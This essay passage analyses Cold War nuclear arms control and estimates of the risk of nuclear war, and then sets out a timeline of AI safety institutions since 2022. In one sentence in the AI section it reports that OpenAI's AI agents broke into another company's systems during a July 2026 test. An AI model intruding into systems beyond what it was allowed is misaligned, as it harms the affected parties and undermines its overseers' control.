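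The lags also depend on the starting event. If one counts from Bravo, the test ban took more than nine years. And crises were so frequent that almost any agreement would have followed one fairly soon. There were at least eight between 1948 and 1962, over Berlin (three times), Korea, the Taiwan Strait (twice), Suez and Hungary, and Cuba. An agreement signed on a random date in that period would have come, on average, about 16 months after the most recent crisis began. The lag of eight or nine months after Cuba is shorter, but not by enough to prove a connection. The change in the Soviet position on the hotline is better evidence of Cuba's influence.

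### Crises without agreements and agreements without crises

The Korean War of 1950–1953 led to no agreement on nuclear weapons. American and Soviet pilots fought each other there, though both governments kept quiet about it. In November 1950, Truman told reporters that his government was considering using the bomb. The American stockpile roughly quadrupled during the war.

One reason is that a crisis can teach leaders to be firmer as easily as more cautious. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, notes how often leaders invoked Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler's demands in 1938. Truman invoked it over Korea and Kennedy over Cuba. In 1950, Stalin was also still in power, and there was no modest proposal for a frightened government to take up. The last serious plan had been for international ownership of the whole nuclear industry.

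The Berlin crisis is a more complicated case, because in the short run it helped to end the test moratorium, the opposite of what Miller's claim would suggest. Khrushchev demanded in 1958 and again in 1961 that Western troops leave the city, and in October 1961 American and Soviet tanks faced each other across the border between East and West Berlin. The four occupying powers did not sign an agreement on Berlin until September 1971.

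But the Berlin crisis may have helped later. Cameron draws on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who argues that Moscow was using Berlin to signal its fear of a West German bomb. By mid-1961 Kennedy was considering a trade in which the Soviet Union would guarantee Western rights in the city and West Germany would renounce nuclear weapons, but he was unwilling to force it on his ally. On this reading, the Berlin crisis made the terms of a settlement clear, and the Cuban crisis made the two leaders willing to accept them. That is plausible, but it makes the general claim very hard to refute, because almost no crisis would count as a failure if it could take effect years later through another one.

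The Antarctic Treaty was one of two treaties that came about without a nuclear crisis. Twelve countries signed it in December 1959, after their scientists had worked together on the continent during the International Geophysical Year, a research program of 1957–1958. Seven of them claimed territory there, and some of the claims overlapped. The treaty set the claims aside without settling them, banned military bases and nuclear explosions, and let each of the twelve inspect any station at any time. The Soviet Union, which had no military secrets to protect in Antarctica, accepted unlimited on-site inspection there while resisting inspections on its own soil.

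The Outer Space Treaty of January 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and on the Moon. Both superpowers had already supported a United Nations resolution to the same effect in October 1963. Neither gave up much, because a missile on the ground was cheaper and easier to control than a bomb in orbit. The treaty did not cover missiles that only pass through space. In November 1967, McNamara disclosed that the Soviet Union appeared to be developing a weapon that would enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit, which he said would not break the treaty.

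The parties to these two treaties gave up so little that the treaties are weak evidence about what it takes to restrain an arsenal. SALT I is a better counter-example, since it limited weapons that both governments valued. A crisis was therefore neither necessary for an agreement nor enough to produce one. A crisis seems to have helped most when a limited measure had already been drafted and both sides could adopt it without inspectors.

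### Nye's account of nuclear learning

The political scientist Joseph Nye (1987) describes a more gradual process in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*. He argues that the two powers learned about nuclear weapons at different rates in five areas: their destructive power, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of each side's forces. What they learned in an area affected the rules they were willing to follow there, and following those rules taught them more.

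For Nye, a government learns in the fuller sense when new knowledge changes what it thinks its interests are. A government that had wanted only to win the arms race, for example, might come to see the race itself as a danger. A government changes only its tactics when it uses new information to pursue the same goals by better means. The U.S. Air Force did this when it saw the Soviet Union keeping its train-based missiles in a garrison and decided that doing the same might be safe enough.

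*Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (Nye, 2011) describes how the two sides reached similar beliefs separately, long before they cooperated. Khrushchev recalled that when he first learned the facts about nuclear weapons, he could not sleep for several days, until he became convinced that nobody could ever use them. Churchill drew a similar conclusion from the hydrogen bomb in 1955. Yet Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not jointly declare until 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought."

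Agreement came sooner in other areas. False alarms and accidents made both governments worry about control of the weapons, so they set up the hotline and, in the early 1970s, signed agreements on accidents and on incidents between warships. Both also found that nuclear exports did not stay peaceful, and in the mid-1960s they began to cooperate against the spread of weapons. Limits on their own arsenals came later. Nye argues that the agreements came in this order because both powers could benefit from a ban on atmospheric tests and a treaty aimed at third countries, whereas on missile numbers one side's gain looked like the other's loss.

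Soldiers and civilians learned different lessons. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, told the deputy director of a government study that he would strike first if he saw Soviet bombers massing for an attack. When the official objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied that it was his own policy. Soviet officers disagreed among themselves. In 1965 one general said the belief that nuclear war could still serve political ends was a dangerous illusion, while a lieutenant colonel warned that giving up on victory in advance would lead to "moral disarmament."

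The arms talks changed who in the Soviet government had access to military information. Early in SALT, Soviet officers complained that the Americans were discussing secret military information in front of the Soviet delegation's civilians. Nye thinks these discussions improved communication inside the Soviet government and helped train a more sophisticated generation of officers.

This account risks being circular, because historians usually infer the learning from the agreements it is meant to explain. Cameron argues instead that the powers' basic interests changed little. Both wanted to remain dominant, and arms control helped them contain three threats to that position: the German question, the spread of nuclear technology to poorer countries, and growing impatience with the Cold War among allies and at home. Governments with those motives would have signed the same treaties without changing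 their thinking.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a restraint lasted after it stopped being convenient. The 1958 moratorium lasted only until Moscow wanted to test again. The test ban has done better, outlasting many crises, but it was easier to keep because both powers could still test underground.

The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* draws a similar distinction between Soviet leaders. Khrushchev often presented peaceful coexistence as a way to defeat capitalism, and Brezhnev insisted on equal security. Gorbachev looked for terms that suited both sides. In 1985 he stopped underground tests without waiting for the United States, and he let American scientists place seismic equipment near Soviet test sites, which his predecessors would probably have considered spying. If learning means a change like Gorbachev's, much of it came after the main treaties, and the agreements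 of 1963–1972 owed more to tactics than Nye suggests.

### Is arms control possible only when nobody needs it?

Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the Reagan administration, doubted that the Soviet government had learned much, and his objection applies beyond the Soviet case. In *House of Cards* (1992), as summarized by the library catalog LibraryCat, he described an arms control paradox: the more strongly states are motivated to fight each other, the less interest they have in significant limits on their weapons. The states that accept such limits are therefore the ones that were unlikely to fight anyway.

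Gray's best evidence comes from before the nuclear age, when a treaty failed as the danger it addressed became serious. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan and two other powers. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and was free of the limits at the end of 1936, five years before it attacked Pearl Harbor.

In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) extends the argument to the Cold War, contending that talks cannot improve relations on their own and that Moscow used American restraint on missile defense after 1972 to build up its strategic warheads. The Soviet Union did add warheads, but the United States also added thousands of strategic warheads under the Interim Agreement, so the Soviet buildup is not good evidence that only one side practiced restraint.

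Defenders of arms control reply that Gray confuses hostility with a wish to fight. The theorists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, quoted in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022), gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to limit its violence if it comes, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. Rivals can share all three. The United States and the Soviet Union reached the Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT I during the Vietnam War. They were hostile, but each feared nuclear war with the other. Gray's rule does not fit these cases unless one considers the agreements unimportant.

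The arms control paradox holds that rivals can reach agreements only when they don't need them. If any agreement that wasn't followed by war can be called unnecessary after the fact, no evidence could count against this claim. A fairer version is that hostility limits how much rivals can agree on. The 1946 negotiations support this version, and so does the order of the later steps, from a communications link to limits on missiles.

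Others argue that arms control is useful even in bad years. The historian Michael Krepon calls deterrence without some reassurance unsafe, in a book reviewed in the Arms Control Association's *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*. The review adds that negotiators can use hard times to prepare for better ones, as they did in the 1970s and early 1980s. Bauer answers the paradox by pointing out that arms control also includes softer measures, such as exchanging information. Supporters quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which is critical of arms control, wanted talks with Russia to resume despite the war in Ukraine. They argued that without talks, each side would build more and know less about the other's forces.

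### What waited on technology and what waited on politics

Nye (2017), in *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict*, puts the wait for the first cooperative agreements at about two decades. Missing technology caused very little of this delay. Teleprinters and telegraph cables were older than the bomb, so engineers could have built the hotline in 1945. In 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet test within days. The United States could therefore have checked compliance with a ban on ordinary atmospheric tests 14 years before it signed one, although explosions in space were harder to detect.

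Because the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors, limits on missiles had to wait for technology. Neither side could reliably count the other's launchers until reconnaissance satellites became available between 1960 and 1962. The lack of satellites explains about 16 years of the 27-year delay before SALT I, and politics explains the rest. The delay also made limits on MIRVs harder to verify, because a ban on flight tests would have worked only before the missiles were in service.

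The ideas behind arms control also took time to develop. The strategist Bernard Brodie set out the basic logic of deterrence by 1946, but he assumed that bombs would be scarce. According to Nye, the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile overturned that assumption within about a decade. The theory of arms control between rivals was still new in 1960, when *Arms Control*, a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, brought together writers with views as different as Henry Kissinger's and Edward Teller's. There was also no experience of nuclear war to test any theory against. Alain Enthoven, a young Pentagon analyst, made this point to a general who argued with him over war plans, replying that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had.

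Political conditions before 1953 were so poor that better diplomacy would probably have achieved little. Stalin was already building a bomb, and the historian David Holloway notes that in 1948 Truman endorsed a policy paper on readiness for atomic warfare. Stalin died in 1953, almost eight years after the first nuclear test. The ten years from his death to the hotline and the test ban offered more opportunities.

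The clearest missed chance came in April 1959, when Eisenhower offered the partial test ban that Khrushchev accepted four years later. If Khrushchev had agreed and kept to it, the two powers would not have carried out the huge atmospheric tests of 1961 and 1962. He might well have withdrawn, since his military wanted those tests, but a treaty would have made leaving more awkward. The hotline could also have come several years earlier, because it cost so little. Strategic limits might have come a year or so sooner if Soviet troops had not invaded Czechoslovakia. With better luck and judgment, the 18-year delay before the test ban might have been about 14 years, and the 27-year delay before strategic limits about 25.

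### How long the agreements lasted

The United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, and the treaty ended in June 2002, after nearly 30 years. President George W. Bush wanted defenses against missiles from countries such as North Korea. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), his administration considered formal arms control unnecessary and even dangerous. During the 1990s, many former advocates of binding treaties had already come to prefer voluntary openness and joint programs to secure former Soviet weapons, which could move faster than treaties that needed long negotiations and a ratification fight.

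Dodge points out that Russia did not respond to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty with a buildup. Instead the two countries signed the Moscow Treaty, which reduced their strategic forces. This counts against predictions of an immediate arms race, but the longer record is less clear. The presidents signed the Moscow Treaty in May 2002, while the ABM Treaty was still in force. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared itself free of START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new strategic weapons as a response to American missile defenses, though he may have wanted them anyway.

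New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend it mainly to the war in Ukraine and to American worries about China's growing arsenal.

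A third large arsenal makes equality much harder to achieve. Suppose the United States insists on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on as many as the United States. Both can be satisfied only if China has none. China has also been unwilling to negotiate limits. Wu Riqiang (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, explains that China, as the weaker party, has put building up its forces ahead of reassuring its rivals and has relied heavily on secrecy. The Soviet Union took much the same position when it refused a freeze in 1964. If China follows the Soviet pattern, it may become more interested in limits as it catches up, but the Soviet Union had only one main rival to match.

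In May 2026 the conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, as the previous two had. Perry World House reports that the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles and still could not get consensus. The failure shows how little the members now agree on, even about a treaty that nearly every country has joined. The treaty still binds its members, and inspections continue.

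Gray's paradox fits the years since 2001 better than 1963–1972. The United States left the ABM Treaty when its relations with Russia were good enough for the treaty to seem unnecessary, and New START expired when relations were too bad for the two countries to replace it. The older agreements are more modest, since none of them limits how many nuclear weapons the two countries may have, but they have lasted longer. The hotline still operates, and the Antarctic Treaty, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty are all still in force.

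## How likely nuclear war was before arms control matured

The danger during the 18 years before the test ban and the 27 before SALT I depended on how likely nuclear war was. The usual measure is the annual probability that a nuclear war begins, which nobody can observe directly. Published estimates range from a few hundredths of one percent to several percent, and most rely heavily on evidence from after 1972.

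### From one year to 27

If the probability of nuclear war is p each year, the chance of avoiding it for T years is (1 − p)^T, and the risk of at least one nuclear war in that time is 1 − (1 − p)^T. The table's 18- and 27-year columns count from the first American test to the test ban and SALT I, respectively. The 14- and 23-year columns count from the first Soviet test to the same agreements.

| Annual probability | 14 years | 18 years | 23 years | 27 years |
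|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| 1% | 13% | 17% | 21% | 24% |
| 3% | 35% | 42% | 50% | 56% |

The starting date matters much less than the annual probability. At 0.1 percent a year, nuclear war before SALT I was very unlikely. At 1 percent, the chance was nearly one in four, and at 3 percent, war was more likely than not.

The formula treats all years alike. In 1946 the United States had a handful of bombs and nobody else had any, while in 1962 it had more than 25,000 warheads and a nuclear-armed rival. The formula also leaves out how many people a war would have killed, a number that rose enormously between those dates.

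### Guesses from the time

Early official studies dealt mostly with accidents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* describes a 1957 report from Sandia, a laboratory that engineered American nuclear weapons, on what odds of an accidental detonation would be acceptable, rather than what the odds were. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), a study for the RAND Corporation, dealt with a single explosion, which might or might not have led to war. It proposed locks on the weapons and more sensors to keep a warhead from firing without authorization. The United States began fitting coded locks in the early 1960s.

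The British physicist and novelist C. P. Snow made a much bolder prediction in December 1960. He told an audience of American scientists that, without an agreement on tests, the arms race would speed up, several more countries would get the bomb, and some of the bombs would go off within ten years at most. He called this a certainty. If certainty means 95 percent, the annual probability of a bomb going off would have been about 26 percent. No bomb went off in war or by accident in that decade, but the 1960s did not fully test his prediction, because the powers signed a test ban in 1963 and fewer countries built bombs than he expected.

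*Accidental War*, a 1962 article by Goldstein and Miller, described two camps on the risk of accidental nuclear war. It called one almost complacent about the military's fail-safe techniques. The other pointed to some 50 known weapons failures, none of which had caused a nuclear explosion.

President Kennedy gave the most famous estimate, putting the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between one in three and even." His adviser Theodore Sorensen reported in the 1965 biography *Kennedy* that the president said this after the crisis. Later accounts changed the remark. The Harvard Gazette (2007) credited the same odds to historians judging in hindsight. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, took them from another writer's footnote and treated them as the odds of nuclear war, whereas Sorensen reported them as the odds that the Soviets would go all the way to war.

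On the other hand, Kennedy did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear missiles to use against an invasion, so a war there might have turned nuclear sooner than he expected. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, reportedly put the chance of nuclear war at 1 percent. The two men's estimates differ by a factor of more than 30, even though they had much the same information.

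### Hellman's chain of four numbers

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, published *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* in 2008. He considered only one route to war, a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis, and multiplied four numbers: the yearly rate of events that could start such a crisis, the chance that one of them does, the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the chance that this use escalates to full-scale war.

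Hellman took the first two numbers from history. He counted three possible starting events in about 50 years, or 0.06 a year: the Cuban crisis itself, Ronald Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba again, and NATO's plan for missile defenses in Eastern Europe. One of the three became a full crisis, so the second number is 0.33. No record exists for the last two numbers, so he let each range from 10 to 50 percent. The low end is 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.02 percent a year, and the high end is about 0.5 percent a year. Over 27 years, the risk is between 0.5 and 13 percent.

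Hellman calls this a lower bound because it omits every other route to war. But it is only as reliable as its inputs. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) point out in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that with so few events, he could have counted none, or six, if history had gone slightly differently.

### Barrett's false alarms

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models a different route to war, in which one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires what it thinks is a counterattack. The model follows an alarm up the American chain of command. When one type of sensor, such as a satellite, detects a possible attack, officers hold a first conference. If a second type, such as radar, also detects a possible attack, they hold another to assess the threat. If they have high confidence in the warning, they brief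 the president, who must decide before the missiles arrive. The president can have up to half an hour, or almost no time if a submarine fires from close by.

The estimate multiplies the rate of false alarms by the chance that an alarm passes each step and the chance that leaders then launch. The alarm rate comes from American records for 1977–1983. For each uncertain input, the model repeatedly draws a random value from a range. The median result is about 0.9 percent a year, and 90 percent of results fall between 0.02 and 7 percent.

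The model's results depend heavily on whether leaders would believe an alarm in calm times. The main version assumes they could, and an alternative version assumes they would believe one only in a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler explain in *Appendix and Supplement* that a crisis is more dangerous because a signal from one type of sensor would then be enough, and losing a sensor to presumed enemy action would itself count as a sign of attack. The model assumes warning systems in use since about 1975, so its figures don't apply to the 1950s, when most of the threat came from bombers that took hours to arrive.

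### Lundgren's estimate for the whole Cold War

Lundgren is the only one of these writers to estimate the risk from 1945 onward. He first estimated the chance of a deliberate war over Cuba at 21.3 percent by averaging the midpoint of Kennedy's odds with Bundy's 1 percent. He then applied Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. He assumed that war would have required a major provocation, such as an American invasion, and that half of such provocations would lead to nuclear war. Since no such provocation occurred, the estimate fell to 11.5 percent. He treated all the other Cold War crises together as equal to a second Cuban crisis that also ended without nuclear war, which lowered the estimate to 7.5 percent for each and 14.3 percent for the two combined.

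For mishaps, he started from a list of 20 American incidents and assumed about as many on the Soviet side. He weighted each incident, counting a false missile warning five times as much as a mishap during a crisis. The weights added up to 100 units of risk over 66 years, and he counted one real mistake. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he had no proof.

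Lundgren estimated that mishaps created a 34.9 percent chance of nuclear war between 1945 and 1989. Adding the deliberate route raises the total to 44.3 percent, or about 1.3 percent a year. Lundgren also calculated the probability one should have expected without knowing how many crises and mishaps there would be. This second estimate includes a third route, a conventional world war that turns nuclear, and comes to 60.9 percent, or 2.1 percent a year.

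These totals depend heavily on a few choices. One could leave out the Petrov incident, since he reported the alarm as false and so arguably no mistake occurred. The mishap risk would then drop from 34.9 to 14.6 percent, and the total from 44.3 to about 27 percent. When Lundgren halved or doubled all his main assumptions, the 44.3 percent total fell to 7.3 percent in the optimistic direction and rose to 91.2 percent in the pessimistic one.

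### A survey and a refusal to guess

The Forecasting Research Institute used surveys rather than a model to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. Open Nuclear Network (2024), its partner in the study, reports that 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, completed the first of two surveys. The median participant spent nine hours on both. According to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the median expert estimate was 5 percent and the median superforecaster estimate was 1 percent.

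The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) suggests that forecasts of this kind could help governments decide how much effort to put into reducing the danger. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting nuclear wars.

Baum and colleagues do not estimate the probability of nuclear war because they think it would require too much guesswork. They describe 14 ways a nuclear war could start. In eight of them, a country wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack. They also list 60 incidents since 1945, including the bombing of Japan, but do not rate how close each came to nuclear war because experts disagree.

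| Estimate | Event | Years covered | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war growing out of a crisis like Cuba | Average over about 50 years, including 1962 | 0.02–0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues | American-Russian war begun by a false alarm | Since about 1975 | 0.9% (0.02–7%) |
| Lundgren, actual events | War from a crisis or mishap | 1945–1989 | 1.3% |
| Lundgren, expected events | The same, plus conventional war turning nuclear | 1945–1989 | 2.1% |
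| Open Nuclear Network, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 2024–2045 | About 0.25% |
| Open Nuclear Network, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 2024–2045 | About 0.05% |

The survey's annual figures are calculated by spreading its medians evenly over 21 years. They reflect what informed people think of the present danger, and can't be used to estimate the danger in the 1950s.

Lundgren's assumptions imply roughly a one-in-four chance of nuclear war in the years before SALT I, about what a constant risk of 1 percent a year would give over the same period. He puts the total risk of the Cuban crisis, including accidents, at 14.1 percent. Two such crises would carry a risk of about 26 percent, and all the crises he counts were over by the end of 1973. The other mishaps of those years add little risk in his model.

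### Danger came in clusters

The match with a constant 1 percent is misleading, because the risk was not spread evenly. In a later book chapter, Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably carried more than 10 percent of all the risk in the 66 years after 1955. A month is 0.13 percent of that time, so that month was at least 75 times as dangerous as the average one. The 60 incidents that Baum and colleagues list are also clustered, with six during the Cuban crisis or in the days just after it. In one, a bear set off an intruder alarm at an air defense site in Minnesota, and the wrong alarm sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, sending nuclear-armed aircraft toward the runway.

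If the Cuban crisis carried a 10 percent risk of nuclear war and each of the other years carried 0.1 percent, the total risk over 27 years would be about 12 percent. A constant risk of 0.5 percent a year gives nearly the same total, but it puts the risk before the crisis at about 8 percent, compared with less than 2 percent in the first scenario.

How much a shorter delay would have helped depends on how the risk was spread over time. If the risk was constant, each year cut from the delay would have removed a similar amount of danger. If most of the danger lay in one crisis, agreements reached a few years earlier would have helped a great deal if they had prevented that crisis or made it safer, and hardly at all otherwise.

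### What survival proves

There was no nuclear war between the bombing of Japan in 1945 and 1972, but this rules out only very high estimates of the annual risk. Even if the risk had been 10 percent a year, the world would have had about a 6 percent chance of getting through those 27 years without a nuclear war.

Suppose someone in 1945 thought that annual probabilities of nuclear war of 0.1, 1 and 3 percent were equally likely. The chances of avoiding nuclear war for 27 years would be 97, 76 and 44 percent respectively. By Bayes's theorem, that person should by 1972 have given the three figures probabilities of about 45, 35 and 20 percent. The evidence favors the lowest figure only slightly. After 81 years without nuclear war, the probabilities would be about 64, 31 and 6 percent, so an annual risk of 1 percent would still be quite plausible.

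Baum and colleagues point out that many of the people now studying the question would not be alive if a large nuclear war had taken place. Researchers are therefore likely to find a record without such a war even if the risk was high, so they should be wary of treating that record as evidence that the risk was low.

Survival also can't separate good management from luck. For that, one has to look at the individual incidents.

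### The case that the danger is exaggerated

In *"On the Brink"—Really?*, the French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that the people in charge of the weapons had behaved carefully, with rare exceptions, and that none of the incidents had come very close to nuclear war. In *The Danger of False Peril*, Stigler (2016) asks whether even the Cuban missile crisis was as dangerous as Kennedy thought.

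Some well-known false alarms support Tertrais's argument. In November 1979, a training tape showing a massive Soviet attack ended up on a live American warning computer. Missile crews went on high alert and bombers prepared to take off, but independent radar and satellite systems showed no missiles, so officers ended the threat conference after six minutes.

Chatham House draws the opposite conclusion from much of the same history, arguing that the world has been lucky and that individuals have several times prevented disaster by disobeying procedure. Petrov is the usual example. The two sides mostly agree on what he did but disagree about whether a sensible officer counts as part of the safety system or as luck. The answer depends on how likely another officer in his place would have been to report an attack and how likely Soviet leaders would have been to act on the report, and neither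 probability is known.

Even the facts are sometimes disputed. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force B-59, a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo, to surface. By one account, the captain ordered the torpedo made ready and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped him from firing it. The submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov had helped calm the captain, but that the crew never came close to firing the torpedo on purpose.

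Tertrais's tally is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each of his 49 cases had carried a 1 percent chance of nuclear war, the combined risk would have been close to 40 percent, yet the chance of getting through all of them would still have been about 61 percent. His stronger argument comes from the details of the cases. Where several safeguards still stood between an error and a launch, the chance of war was probably far below 1 percent, and Lundgren's weights for such cases may well be too high. That argument works better for technical faults than for October 1962, when both governments were deliberately taking risks.

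### Whether the risk fell after 1963 or 1972

Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, writes that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis. History partly supports him. After Berlin and Cuba, the superpowers did not face each other directly in the same way again. The Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 were serious, but they were backing other countries' armies. By the 1970s both had many missiles on submarines, which a surprise attack could not easily destroy, so leaders had less reason to fear losing their arsenals if they waited.

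Incidents did not become less frequent that early. Baum and colleagues list 19 from before the test ban, about one a year. The rate was slightly higher between the test ban and SALT I, with 11 incidents in nearly nine years, and lower after SALT I, with 30 in 46 years. But the list is incomplete and covers the United States best. It also counts the Cuban crisis and a 1968 study of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam as one incident each, so it is weak evidence of how the risk changed.

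Models that emphasize false alarms suggest that the danger rose again later. Lundgren assumes that from about 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union were under pressure to launch on warning, meaning before the enemy's missiles landed. He estimates that a crisis like Cuba in that period would have carried a 36.9 percent risk, compared with 14.1 percent in 1962. By his figures, the decade from 1979 to 1989 was about as dangerous as the whole period before it, even though the hotline, the test ban and SALT I were in place. These estimates depend on how ready leaders were to launch on warning, and Barrett and colleagues note that analysts still disagree about whether and when the two countries adopted that policy.

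The risk of deliberate war probably fell after 1963, since the dispute over Berlin had eased and both leaders had been frightened. The risk of war by false alarm probably rose in the late 1970s, from a level that nobody has measured. It is harder to say how much arms control contributed to either change. The agreements before 1972 did not give leaders more time to judge a warning, and SALT I allowed the number of warheads to grow.

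Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. The American false-alarm figures used in these models begin in 1977. With comparable logs from the 1960s, researchers could tell whether alarms became more frequent or were just better documented. Soviet records of who received each warning, and what they were prepared to do about it, would be even more useful because they could show whether several safeguards remained in incidents like Petrov's or only one.

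## AI safety institutions since 2023 on the same timeline

The best AI equivalent of July 1945 on the nuclear timeline is 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next). The technology was several years old, but ChatGPT brought it to the attention of the public and of heads of government, who set up most of today's AI safety institutions within four years.

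The comparison with the first nuclear test is imperfect, because the ChatGPT of 2022 could not do anything like the harm of a bomb. A count from the first serious danger might start in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, or that danger may not have arrived yet. Either way, nearly all of the institutions came early. A count from the scientific breakthrough would start in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, but the nuclear count should then start with the discovery of fission in 1938. The count for AI could also start with the arrival of a serious rival, perhaps in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones.

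The table applies each choice to the channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, and to the 1963 hotline.

| AI starting point | Nuclear counterpart | Years to the AI incident channel | Years to the hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | Discovery of fission, December 1938 | 14.0 | 24.5 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | First nuclear test, July 1945 | 3.8 | 17.9 |
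| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | First Soviet test, August 1949 | 1.7 | 13.8 |

The AI delay varies by a factor of eight depending on the starting point, but in every row it is at least ten years shorter than the nuclear delay. These figures measure only the time to an agreement, which is the easiest of the four stages to reach.

### What governments have set up

| Step | Date counted | Stage on that date | Years since 30 November 2022 |
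|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese rules on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | In force | 0.7 |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Agreed | 0.9 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 | Operating | 0.9 |
| EU AI Act | 1 August 2024 | In force | 1.7 |
| US AI Safety Institute's first testing agreements | 29 August 2024 | Operating | 1.7 |
| Council of Europe convention | 5 September 2024 | Agreed | 1.8 |
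| International network of institutes, first meeting | 20 November 2024 | Operating | 2.0 |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | 26 August 2025 | Agreed | 2.7 |
| UN dialogue, first session | 6 July 2026 | Operating | 3.6 |
| US-China incident channel | 25 September 2026 | Agreed | 3.8 |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Agreed, voluntary | 3.8 |

China acted first, with rules that require companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. These rules constrain what companies release, but they mostly govern what chatbots may say, including about politics.

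Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." They promised to cooperate but did not agree to any limits on AI. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit with staff from an existing task force, and the institute published its first test results in May 2024. It tests models with the developers' cooperation and has no power to block a release.

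The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mission stressed American competitiveness, resistance to foreign regulation, and a narrower set of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It kept testing, and *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

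Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The international network, which links ten institutes and government offices but not China's, also dropped "safety" from its name that December. The new names reflect a change in political mood more than a halt in the work.

American policy on companies' duties has changed more sharply. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than 15 months later. An order Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to some new models up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order explicitly states that it creates no licensing requirement. They also say it is unclear whether CAISI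 will use this access for its testing.

The White House accord is voluntary too. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters (2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the companies meet the first deadline, the accord will be operating about four years after ChatGPT's release. It will constrain them only if an auditor's findings lead a company to change or delay a release.

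The European Union has gone furthest in binding law. Its AI Act has banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior, since February 2025. Since August 2025 it has also required developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and policing, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, five years after ChatGPT's release. Some of the Act's main duties will therefore start more than three years after it took effect, so the date a law takes effect can be misleading.

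The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization with 46 members, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, leaves out national defense, and lets each country choose how to apply it to private companies. It therefore does little about military AI or the race between developers.

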